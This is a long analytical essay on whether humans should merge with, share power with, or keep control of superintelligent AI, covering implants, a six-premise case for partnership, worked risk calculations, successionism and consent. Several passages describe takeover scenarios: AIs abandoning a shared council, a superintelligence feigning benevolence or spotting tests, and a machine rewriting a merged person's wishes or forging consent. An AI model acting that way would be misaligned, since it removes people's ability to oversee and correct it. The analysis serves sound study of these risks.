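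Kissinger and his co-authors write that brain implants might help people communicate with machines, challenge them, learn what they have discovered, and convince them that humans are worth having as equal partners. They add that real parity would probably take more than implants, perhaps even a hereditary line of humans designed to work with AI.

They call extreme self-redesign "generally undesirable" and write that evolving humans to suit AIs "cannot be our current preference". They would rather make AI more like us, but they warn that people may soon have to seriously consider changing humans instead.

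Coverage of the book can make it seem more favorable to altering humans than it is. The Washington Times (2024) opened its report with the warning that humanity must prepare to no longer be in charge of Earth. It then said that people might need to consider engineering themselves, and mentioned only later that the book calls such redesign undesirable. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor found the book cautiously optimistic about brain-computer interfaces. The book is more open to implants than to inherited changes, but it states that it would generally prefer not to adapt humans to AI.

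The book names several dangers:

- Humanity could split into several lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others", which might deepen existing inequalities.
- People might come to depend on the machines both physically and psychologically, and be unable to challenge or leave them.
- They might not even realise that they had merged, and ordinary people might not be able to spot a defect, or a betrayal, in someone with machine-like abilities.
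- Redesigned people might be so different that the process had not really saved humanity.

Kissinger and his co-authors don't think making AI more like us would be easy. They don't regard good and evil as self-evident, and they don't want one culture to dictate morality to another, so they suggest that machines learn different rules in different countries. They also doubt it would be safe to train an AI to understand people and then hope it respects them.

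### What merging would have to achieve

Merging with machines would save people from irrelevance only if the link between brain and machine could carry enough information, the human part contributed something, and the person survived the change.

Musk's bandwidth argument concerns how slowly people communicate compared with machines. Ordinary English conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, or 15 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so speech conveys roughly 15 bits per second, leaving aside tone of voice. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 years to say what a terabit connection can send in one second.

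A faster link would not be enough, however. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. At that rate it could deliver the text of a 100,000-word novel in about five seconds, but nobody could understand a novel that quickly. Either the brain would have to think faster too, or the machine would have to process the text and pass on a summary, in which case the person would know only what the machine included in it.

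The human part would also need to contribute something the machine could not get more easily elsewhere. The wage ceiling depends on the same comparison, though here the human and the machine share one mind. Chess is a discouraging example. For some years after computers overtook the best human players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, much as Vinge had hoped. Programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

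But people might contribute aims instead of skill. If the human part decided what the joint mind was trying to do, it could matter a great deal while doing almost none of the work, much as a thermostat controls how warm a house is while using a tiny fraction of the boiler's energy.

It is less clear whether the person would survive. Vinge thought that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little connection to the person it had once been. He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would make it hard to tell where one person ended and the next began.

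### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

Today's brain-computer interfaces are much more modest, but they meet a more urgent need for their users. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in 2016, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance explains in *The Merge*, a profile for LIFE magazine, that a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of Arbaugh's brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about where he wants a cursor to go, it moves, so he can play chess, send messages and shop online.

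More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, 2026). In November 2026 the company announced that it had permission to run what it called the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial gathers the main evidence a regulator needs before approving a device for sale. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, may be able to join. The implant remains experimental, and it doesn't cure ALS or paralysis. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists a speech study and a planned study of artificial vision.

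Some of the most impressive results are in restoring speech. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to ALS. An implant from the BrainGate research trial now turns his attempts to speak into a computer-generated voice, and he can talk for twelve hours at a stretch. In September 2026 Paradromics, another implant company, announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

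Reading the brain from outside the skull is less accurate. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers while they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their system got an average of 29% of characters wrong when it used the brain's magnetic fields and 65% wrong when it used electrodes on the scalp.

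These figures are hard to compare. Jones (2026) points out in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the usual scores count only the words a system supports. If a device is 95% accurate on its vocabulary, but that vocabulary covers only half of what its user wants to say, she can communicate less than half of it.

Even a perfect speech implant would only let its user communicate at the 15 bits per second of ordinary conversation. That would be wonderful for someone who can't speak, but Musk's complaint about talking to a tree is that this speed is too slow. He has nevertheless said that Neuralink could one day provide "superhuman cybernetic abilities", according to The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). None of these results shows a device making anyone cleverer. The devices also mostly carry information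 out of the brain, whereas a merger would need a great deal to go in.

Hardware is another obstacle because every thread pushed into the brain displaces tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes. Neuralink's patent describes a different approach, in which neurons grown outside the body are laid on the brain's surface and grow into it, but a patent is not evidence that this works in people.

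Time may be the biggest difficulty. Neuralink had implanted 12 people by September 2025, according to Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. Going from 12 to 30 in fourteen months is a doubling roughly every eleven months. At that pace, it would still take about 25 years to reach everybody on Earth, and they would have only today's cursor and speech devices. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expects an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to help humans keep their grasp on the world, but the fusion has to happen before machines become too capable for people to keep up.

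A superintelligence could perhaps design much better implants very quickly. But people would then be letting an AI that already far outmatched them rebuild their brains. They would need to know beforehand that it was trustworthy, so they could not rely on merging to make it safe.

### A mind that is 1%, 50% or 99.9% machine

In an experimental system from Rutgers University, a machine does most of the work of composing a message, but the user still chooses what to say. According to the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the user wears a cap of sensors and picks from words and phrases on a screen. A language model suggests the phrases. A patient who wants water might be offered "Please pour me a glass of water", which is much quicker to choose than to spell out. In tests, the system conveyed meaning nearly three times as fast as an older method that predicts words from a dictionary.

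If the screen shows eight phrases, choosing one conveys three bits. The sentence about water is 31 characters long, or about 31 bits by the earlier estimate, so the model supplies most of the information. Yet the patient is clearly in charge, because her thirst started the exchange and she can reject every suggestion and spell something else.

A local councillor with an implant might have to vote on whether to close a village school. At first the machine does 1% of her thinking. It reminds her of people's names and finds the school's budget. She can switch it off and still do her job, so the decision is still hers.

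Some years later the machine does half of the thinking. It predicts what closing the school would do to the village and raises considerations that feel to her like her own ideas, so she can no longer always tell where a thought began. One could test who decides by asking whether her vote would have changed if she had cared more about village schools, and whether it would have changed if the machine's makers had wanted another result. She is still deciding if only her own concern would have changed it, but if the makers' wishes would have changed it too, she shares the decision with people who were never elected. She may also be unable to disconnect, because half of what she knows about the council is in the machine.

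If a councillor merges with a machine that does 99.9% of their combined thinking, the machine does 999 times as much thinking as her brain. What takes it one second would take her more than a quarter of an hour. The machine could wait for her approval, but then the joint mind would be nearly as slow as an ordinary councillor. If it doesn't wait, it will settle most questions before she knows they have come up.

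She might still set the joint mind's aims, as the thermostat does for a boiler. A golden share in a company similarly lets someone with a tiny stake veto certain decisions. But a boiler can't rewire its thermostat, and company law protects a golden share from the other shareholders. A machine that can write to her neurons might change what she wants, or produce the signal that counts as her consent, and the joint mind would then sincerely report that it was doing what it wished.

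Merging is in one respect more dangerous than partnership between separate parties. If the AI part of a joint mind cheats the human part, there may be nobody left in a position to complain, whereas a separate human partner might notice and object.

The human part would be irrelevant if the machine could remove it without losing anything the joint mind wanted. One way to test this would be to ignore the signals from the councillor's brain for a week and see whether any decisions changed. If none did, she would be irrelevant, even if she felt more powerful than ever. If the machine made up 1% of the joint mind, ignoring her would almost certainly change some decisions, and at 50% it probably would. At 99.9% it would do so only if the machine had been built to depend on her aims and could not alter them.

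The councillor could reach 99.9% in two ways. Engineers could add machinery to her intact brain, in which case disconnecting the machinery would leave the original woman, perhaps confused. Or they could replace her brain cell by cell, in which case there would be no original woman left to separate from the machinery.

Merging with machines gradually does not settle whether the person survives. If she lost 0.1% of her remaining original characteristics each day, she would not notice the daily change, but after ten years less than 3% would be left. People also change enormously between the ages of five and fifty, and we still count them as the same person. But unlike the machines she merges with, most of what shapes a growing child is not owned by a company with plans for the child.

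One writer on LessWrong hopes that people and AI will become as inseparable as human cells and their mitochondria. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria, and most of their ancestors' genes have since vanished or moved to the cell's nucleus. They remain indispensable but have little control over the cell. If people held the same place in a larger mind, they would escape irrelevance without gaining a share in its decisions.

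### Power over the merged and the unmerged

Merging might also divide people. A reader of Vinge's draft warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge hoped that merged people would treat the rest kindly, perhaps even letting them seem to be masters of godlike slaves, though the merged people would hold the real power.

People might not have much choice about merging with machines. Once merged applicants start winning the best jobs, anyone unmerged would have to choose between the operation and lower pay, and parents would face the same pressure for their children. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until such technology can augment the children's intelligence. For people who refuse to merge, losing a job to someone who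 is mostly AI would differ little from losing it to an AI.

People who merged with machines would be under the control of any company they depended on for repairs and updates. Current Affairs argues that Musk can't be trusted with a device in people's heads. A more trustworthy owner wouldn't solve the problem, since he might sell the company, go bankrupt or receive orders from a government. Changing products would be harder than replacing a phone for someone who kept half her memories in the device, and the company could use it to change how she felt about leaving.

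The Rutgers system avoids some of this by running its language model on a local computer, so private messages don't have to travel over the internet. That works for choosing phrases, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a machine that did 999 times as much thinking would probably not fit in a skull. Most of the joint mind would then be in a data centre, whose owner could read it, alter it or cut it off.

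Competition could then remove the human part. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so people would build more dangerous machines to get ahead of their rivals. Requiring the human part to approve decisions is such a rule. If the machine reaches a decision in a thousandth of a second and the person takes a second to approve it, removing the person makes the process about a thousand times faster.

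A law could forbid joint minds to drop their human parts, but inspectors would have to tell whether a person was really making decisions or their neurons were only firing when prompted. Someone would also have to enforce the law against minds much more capable than any unmerged police force. Merged people would therefore still need the courts and inspectors that merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

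## The argument for accepting the risks of partnership

Contracts and brain implants would both leave people needing some way to enforce the rules against a superintelligence. The case for partnership is that people should accept this danger because the alternatives are worse. It has six premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. People will not be able to command it for ever.
3. Without a share in decisions, they will end up subjugated or irrelevant.
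4. People can set up a partnership with it and keep that partnership going.
5. The risks of partnership are smaller than those of the alternatives, or easier to reverse.
6. Humanity's continued standing, meaning its say over its own future, is worth the price.

Few writers accept all six premises. *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism* is committed to premises 3, 4 and 5 because it rejects every long-term future except true partnership. Salib and Goldstein defend premises 4 and 5, but mainly for AI that could still lose a war with humanity. Vinge accepted the first three but could not show that amplifying human minds was safer, as premise 5 requires.

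The computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), accepts premises 1 and 2 but has little attachment to premise 6. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps: no government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and he thinks we should be proud of this.

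Premise 1 has critics too. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders' story that superintelligence is inevitable. But suppose someone does build it.

### Can people command a superintelligence for ever?

The words "for ever" make premise 2 easier to defend than it sounds. If people had a 1% chance of losing command each year, they would have about a 50% chance of keeping it for 69 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of keeping it for 1,000 years. So the premise could be true even if people stayed in command for several generations, which would give them a long time to look for something better than a risky partnership.

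The last step in Sutton's argument, that the most intelligent things gain power, fits humans and chimpanzees better than it fits relations among humans, where brilliant mathematicians mostly obey politicians. That example is only somewhat reassuring, because a superintelligence would by definition also plan and persuade better than politicians. But an AI with no aims of its own might have no use for power.

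Sutton also has a moral objection to commanding AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that it might sometimes be appropriate to regard AI as a citizen rather than a tool. This is a reason to stop commanding AI even if people could continue, but it holds only if an AI can be wronged.

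Evidence for premise 2 tends to count against premise 4, since a superintelligence that could escape any command could presumably escape any contract too. Both premises can still be true, because an AI might resist orders but keep a bargain that served its aims, just as a man who would run away from a slave-owner may work for years for an employer who pays him. Unless the AI values partnership for its own sake, then, the argument works only if the AI is too strong for people to command but not yet strong enough to do without them.

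### Are subjugation and irrelevance the only alternatives?

Once an AI makes all the important decisions and no longer needs people, premise 3 is close to true by definition. People who would refuse its rule are subjugated, and people who accept it are politically irrelevant. The AI might let them run their own affairs, but they couldn't stop it from intervening later.

However, the lives of irrelevant people could vary enormously. They might struggle to buy food, or they might live very comfortably on a tiny share of the reachable universe, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes. Someone who expects the comfortable version can accept premise 3 and still see no reason to take risks to avoid irrelevance.

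Scott Alexander, who defends handing control to a fully aligned AI, seems to think this way. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes him contrasting two visions, neither of which requires people to keep a share in decisions. In the first, scientists get the time and resources to solve the alignment problem. In the second, which he calls "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave", governments ban smarter-than-human AI for good.

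Premise 3 also does not mention the future in which people stay in command of AI. Only premise 2 rules out that future, and only in the long run.

### Can people keep a partnership going?

Trade protects people only while they have something the AI wants, and if people merged with the AI, the human part of the joint mind would still need protection.

*Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve* draws a more hopeful answer from biology. It claims that the only relationships that lasted were those in which two living things share power inside one body and neither can survive alone. But flowers and the insects that pollinate them have depended on each other for many millions of years in separate bodies. The mitochondria example also leaves out failures, since cells presumably digested many other bacteria that got inside them.

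The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* uses biology more cautiously. It describes a working group that explored symbiogenesis, in which organisms combine into new forms of life, as an alternative to picturing AI as a ruler or a servant. The analogy may help people imagine a partnership, but it isn't evidence that one would last.

People could probably set up a partnership with a moderately powerful AI. Keeping it after the AI has surpassed them is much harder, and the case for premise 4 currently depends on the hope that the AI would want the partnership to continue.

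### Which failures could people reverse?

Premise 5 compares the risks of partnership with those of doing without it. People who refuse partnership might lose their jobs or political power, and they might also try to command a superintelligence and fail.

| What goes wrong | What would make it likely | How bad it could get | What might reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partnership fails early | People misjudge an AI that is still fairly weak | Serious damage, perhaps a war | People can still run things without the AI |
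| A partnership fails late | The AI stops needing people, or its aims change | Subjugation or extinction | Very little, unless other AIs help |
| People become economically irrelevant | Machines do all the work for less money | Hunger in a rich economy | Taxes and payments, while voters still have power |
| People become politically irrelevant under human rulers | Machines replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Permanent tyranny | Quarrels among the rulers, or a dispute over succession |
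| People lose command of an AI | They rely on controls that it can defeat | Subjugation or extinction | Very little |

Nobody has good figures for how likely these outcomes are. Many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That figure doesn't help people choose between partnership and its alternatives, because it doesn't give the risk of each one separately.

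A partnership that fails late could end in the subjugation it was meant to prevent. Suppose people and AIs hold equal numbers of seats on a council that controls the power grid. The council works well for thirty years, and the last human engineers retire. Then the AI members stop attending and run the grid themselves. The human members can still meet and vote, but their votes have no effect. After helping the AIs for thirty years, they are in the same position as if an AI had conquered them. If the AIs had kept attending and treated them kindly, the result would have been benevolent rule.

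The thirty good years would have told people little about what came next. *The Dangers of ASI* points out that a malicious superintelligence could provide a decade of paradise before deciding that people were no longer necessary. The century of cooperation before Stock's AI switches itself off would be an equally poor guide. In both cases, partnership makes the eventual failure worse because people give up the skills and equipment they would need to recover.

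This doesn't refute premise 5, because partnership could still be the better choice if refusing it leads to subjugation even more often. People could also make partnership easier to leave. They might share decisions about only a few things at first, let each agreement expire unless both sides renew it, and run hospitals without AI for one week a year. Such precautions would be expensive, and competitors who skipped them would get ahead. They would also help most in the early years, when failure is least dangerous anyway.

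One advantage of refusing partnership is that people may be able to accept it later, whereas they may be unable to withdraw once they accept. But an AI that is growing stronger may offer worse terms each year.

### A worked decision

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the decision depends on them. A good partnership is worth 1, a failed one 0.1, lasting human control 0.9 and irrelevance 0.3. Let *p* be the chance that a partnership succeeds. On average, accepting it is worth

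*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9*p*.

Suppose refusing leads to irrelevance with probability *r*, and otherwise to lasting human control. On average, refusing is worth

0.3*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*) = 0.9 − 0.6*r*.

Partnership is the better bet when

*p* > (0.8 − 0.6*r*)/0.9.

If *r* is 0.6, refusing is worth 0.54, and partnership is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 49%. If *r* is 0.2, refusing is worth 0.78, and the threshold rises to about 76%. The next table starts from the 49% case and changes one input at a time.

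| Change | Chance of success the partnership needs |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Refusing leads to irrelevance with probability 0.2 | 76% |
| Refusing leads to irrelevance with probability 0.9 | 29% |
| Irrelevance is worth 0.6 | 69% |
| Irrelevance is worth 0.1 | 36% |
| A good partnership is worth only 0.8 | 63% |
| A failed partnership is worth 0 | 54% |
| Lasting human control is worth 1 | 53% |
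| Refusing has a 10% chance of ending in subjugation (0.1), and a 30% chance of human control | 40% |

The result depends largely on how likely irrelevance is and how bad it would be. Someone who expects humans to keep control, and expects people to live well even if they become irrelevant, should accept only a very safe partnership. For example, if refusing leads to irrelevance with probability 0.2 and irrelevance is worth 0.6, the threshold is about 82%. A pessimist on both points might accept a partnership that will probably fail. Two people can therefore agree about how trustworthy an AI is and still disagree about whether to share power with it.

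The value of a failed partnership has less effect than one might expect, because 0.1 is already so low. That figure is an average, which could combine a 40% chance of extinction (0), a 40% chance of harsh subjugation (0.1) and a 20% chance of comfortable irrelevance (0.3).

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar calculation about whether to build superintelligence at all. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because people now alive will otherwise die of something else, as 170,000 do every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because anyone who declines to play that game is safe.

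Suppose people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that medicine designed by a superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everybody, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to one third.

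The calculation counts only people who already exist, so it gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of a more plausible one. The basic version also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He tries several versions that allow for such caution, and they favour somewhat longer delays but reach broadly the same conclusion.

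Even if Bostrom is right, his argument gives little reason to prefer partnership. The extra years come from medicine, which a superintelligence could supply just as well as a benevolent ruler or under human command as it could as a partner. A longer life is therefore a reason to build superintelligence, but a reason to share power with it only if sharing power makes the medicine more likely to arrive or the disaster less likely.

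### Why averages mislead when losses are permanent

If a partnership had a 60% chance of success in the worked decision, accepting it would be worth 0.64 on average and refusing it 0.54. But people would either get the good partnership or be stuck with the failed one, and neither is worth 0.64. A company that makes hundreds of small bets can expect its gains to cover its losses, but humanity would make this bet once and could not use later gains to repair the damage.

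But irrelevance might be permanent too, so caution doesn't automatically favour refusing. If it is permanent, the chance of permanent loss is 40% with partnership and 60% with refusal. Someone who wants to minimise that chance should therefore choose partnership, while someone who wants to rule out the worst outcome should refuse, because a failed partnership is worth only 0.1 and irrelevance is worth 0.3.

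A one-off comparison also ignores the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose people could put off the choice for ten years, with a 20% chance of becoming irrelevant in the meantime, and then find out for certain whether the partnership would work. If it would, they accept it and get 1. If it wouldn't, they refuse and get 0.54. The average is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.54) ≈ 0.71,

which is better than accepting now. Waiting stays better as long as the chance of becoming irrelevant in the meantime is below about 34%. The benefit shrinks if research can't reveal what the AI will do, which is likely if the AI can recognise a test.

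In Bostrom's model, waiting can also be the best choice. If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years, after which the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is only about eight months, because people keep dying of other causes while they wait.

Small risks also add up if people take them repeatedly. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

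A partnership faces a similar problem, since it could fail in any year. It would need an annual risk of failure below about 0.7% to have a 49% chance of lasting a century, and below about 0.3% to have a 76% chance. A partnership that failed after ninety years would still have given people ninety good years, so it should be valued at more than 0.1, although people born after the failure would benefit little from those years.

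### Should AI succeed humanity?

Some people reject premise 6 because they would be content for AI to replace humanity. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* traces this idea through computer science. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a "post-biological life" in which "the children of our minds" flourish. It also quotes Sutton, who has said people should not resist succession even though the machines may "displace us from existence".

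Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium devoted to creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could be just a tool. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Teslo cites an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", but doesn't think such views are common. However, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology in favour of letting AI set humanity's goals might soon gain support.

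A person can accept the argument for succession without disliking people. *The standard case for delaying AI* observes that in most extinction scenarios civilisation ends completely. But AIs that wiped out humanity might go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies. A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible regardless of who has it, can't assume that such a future would be worthless.

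This greatly changes the worked decision. Someone who values a world of AI successors at 0.5 might value a failed partnership at 0.5 too. With the other numbers unchanged and *r* at 0.6, they would accept a partnership with only an 8% chance of success.

Much depends on what the successors would be like. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander writes that it would be a loss, maybe a total one, if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever. He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals. If the machines felt nothing, they might fill galaxies with activity that benefited nobody, and a utilitarian should then value the failed partnership at 0.

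*A case against successionism* argues that an AI might replace people and then fail to flourish, leaving nobody to try again. An AI that keeps improving has to modify itself, and it may stop improving if it is too cautious, or its code may deteriorate if it is too eager. Getting this balance right for millions of years could be much harder than destroying humanity. Even committed successionists therefore have a reason to keep people around, at least until the successor has proved itself.

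Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, criticises a view he used to hold. He grants that machines will surpass people at practically everything, but asks on whose authority they would take over. A family that is cleverer and kinder than its neighbours still isn't entitled to their house. He also thinks replacement is less likely than its supporters expect, because people want to go on existing and won't invest in their own removal. This second argument is weaker, since companies might invest in something that removed people by accident.

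Sutton suggested that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough reason to hand over power, because the Nazis were human too, and people would worry about giving it to a future generation of them. He would rather give AI good values, much as parents give their children good values without planning their whole lives. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. By that standard, succession would have to wait until people volunteered for it, and there is little sign that most would.

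One reply, discussed in *Alignment and succession*, is that people are entitled to go on living and keep their power even if somebody "proved" that something else was more optimal. A critic in the paper calls this self-defeating, because the founders of AI companies could protect their businesses from argument in the same way. But a right to protect yourself doesn't normally include a right to endanger everybody else, so people who refuse to be replaced have a stronger claim than companies that want to build the replacement.

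### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Torres quotes Sam Altman as saying that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

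Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, goes further. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him accusing Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page of wanting to play dice with humanity's future. He would make it a crime to build AI that could overpower people and had its own self-interest by design. Such a law would rule out many of the partnerships considered here, because the AI partner would have superhuman abilities and aims of its own.

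Any patient can refuse an operation. Häggström points out that giving everyone on Earth the same veto over AI would amount to a ban, and that a similar rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he says a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

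Refusing also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from superintelligence and more to gain, so they should generally want it sooner than people who are comfortable. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure might reasonably accept a danger that her healthy granddaughter would not, though she might also vote against it for her granddaughter's sake. Either way, a majority vote would let some people decide how much danger others must live with.

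The people who build AI may also be unusually willing to take risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might also gain disproportionate profits and glory.

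Nobody has asked the world's population about partnership. Torres writes that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want AI to take over, but that is a guess, and someone who opposes rule by AI might still favour sharing some decisions with it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". The signatories weren't a representative sample, so their number doesn't show what a referendum would decide.

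Winning a referendum might not be enough to make a partnership legitimate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies several theories of political legitimacy to superintelligence. John Rawls required a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. A council shared with AIs might meet both standards as long as its human members could follow the AIs' reasons. If the AIs' proposals became too complicated for anyone to check, the humans would be endorsing things they didn't understand.

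*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains why consent can then stop working. People normally authorise a government on conditions and can withdraw their support if it breaks them. But if everyone considers an AI superintelligent, nobody seems qualified to reject its judgement, so the authorisation becomes unconditional. People would need to be able to leave the partnership without first proving to the AI that they were right. Otherwise they would also be binding everyone born later, as they would with a vote for handover.

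## Other options: not building superintelligence, limiting it, or keeping it under human control

A vote against partnership would achieve little if somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. The man at an AI company who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI also said that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point". If he is right, people can choose only how to live with it, but otherwise they could also refuse to build it, limit it, or try to stay in control of it.

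### Is someone bound to build it?

The usual reason for thinking so is competition. A company that stops will lose customers and staff to one that carries on, and a government that stops may face a rival with better weapons. Aguirre (2025), who opposes the race in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers. He adds that governments talk publicly about economic leadership but privately expect AI to change warfare as much as nuclear weapons did.

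Falling costs would also make a ban on superintelligence harder to maintain. Suppose it would take $10 billion to train a superintelligence today, and the cost halves every year. In ten years it would be about $10 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Suppose also that each group able to build a superintelligence has a 1% chance per year of breaking the ban. With three such groups, the ban has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. With 100 groups, it has about one chance in 23,000.

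People who say they cannot stop building superintelligence may mean that they cannot stop alone. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says some people in San Francisco's AI industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. A law that bound every company would remove much of their reason to keep going. Competition keeps any single company from preventing superintelligence, but that doesn't make it impossible to prevent.

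In autumn 2026, a dispute arose over whether AI researchers who are worried about the technology should quit and warn the public, a strategy known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA. If there is no pause, he wants the more careful companies to build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both involve the supposed good guys accelerating. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

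If the leading company is three months ahead and quits, its rivals will reach the same point about three months later. Quitting achieves much more than that delay only if it persuades other companies or a government to stop too, so the dispute is largely about how much public warnings can change politics.

Past restraint with other technologies is somewhat encouraging. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it, but the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Human cloning has been within reach for about a generation, and no country has adopted it. Neither case is very similar to AI, however. A cloned genius would take twenty years to grow up, while a better AI can start earning money within months.

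Even if superintelligence is inevitable, its timing may matter a great deal. Death is inevitable too, but people still try to postpone it. An extra generation would give researchers time to learn how to build superintelligence more safely.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has criticised writers who first warned about disempowerment and later called it inevitable and good. His main example was Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, which wants to automate all work. In 2023 Barnett described a very bad future in which people cede power to AIs whose values then drift. Two years later, he and his colleagues argued that full automation was inevitable and that people should hasten it. Kulveit suspects that people who have staked their careers and fortunes on automation will try hard not to notice that they have a choice.

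Barnett replied that his views had changed less than Kulveit inferred. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, if people transferred power to them peacefully through law and trade.

Kulveit's suspicion about motives doesn't show that the argument for inevitability is wrong. His better point is that Barnett's original scenario left a possible way out. No AI in it was deceiving people on a large scale, so they could have used AI to foresee the danger and ask how to avoid it. A critic of Kulveit replied that humanity might need centuries to coordinate well enough to do that, and may have only decades. This is a serious reason to worry that people won't stop in time, but it doesn't show that they can't.

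### What Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (the ability to handle many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). A system can have some of these properties without the others, as the following examples show.

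| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Low | Low | Superhuman at chess |
| A driverless taxi | High | Low | About human level at driving |
| An adviser on every subject that acts only on request | Low | High | High |
| An AI that runs a company by itself | High | High | High |

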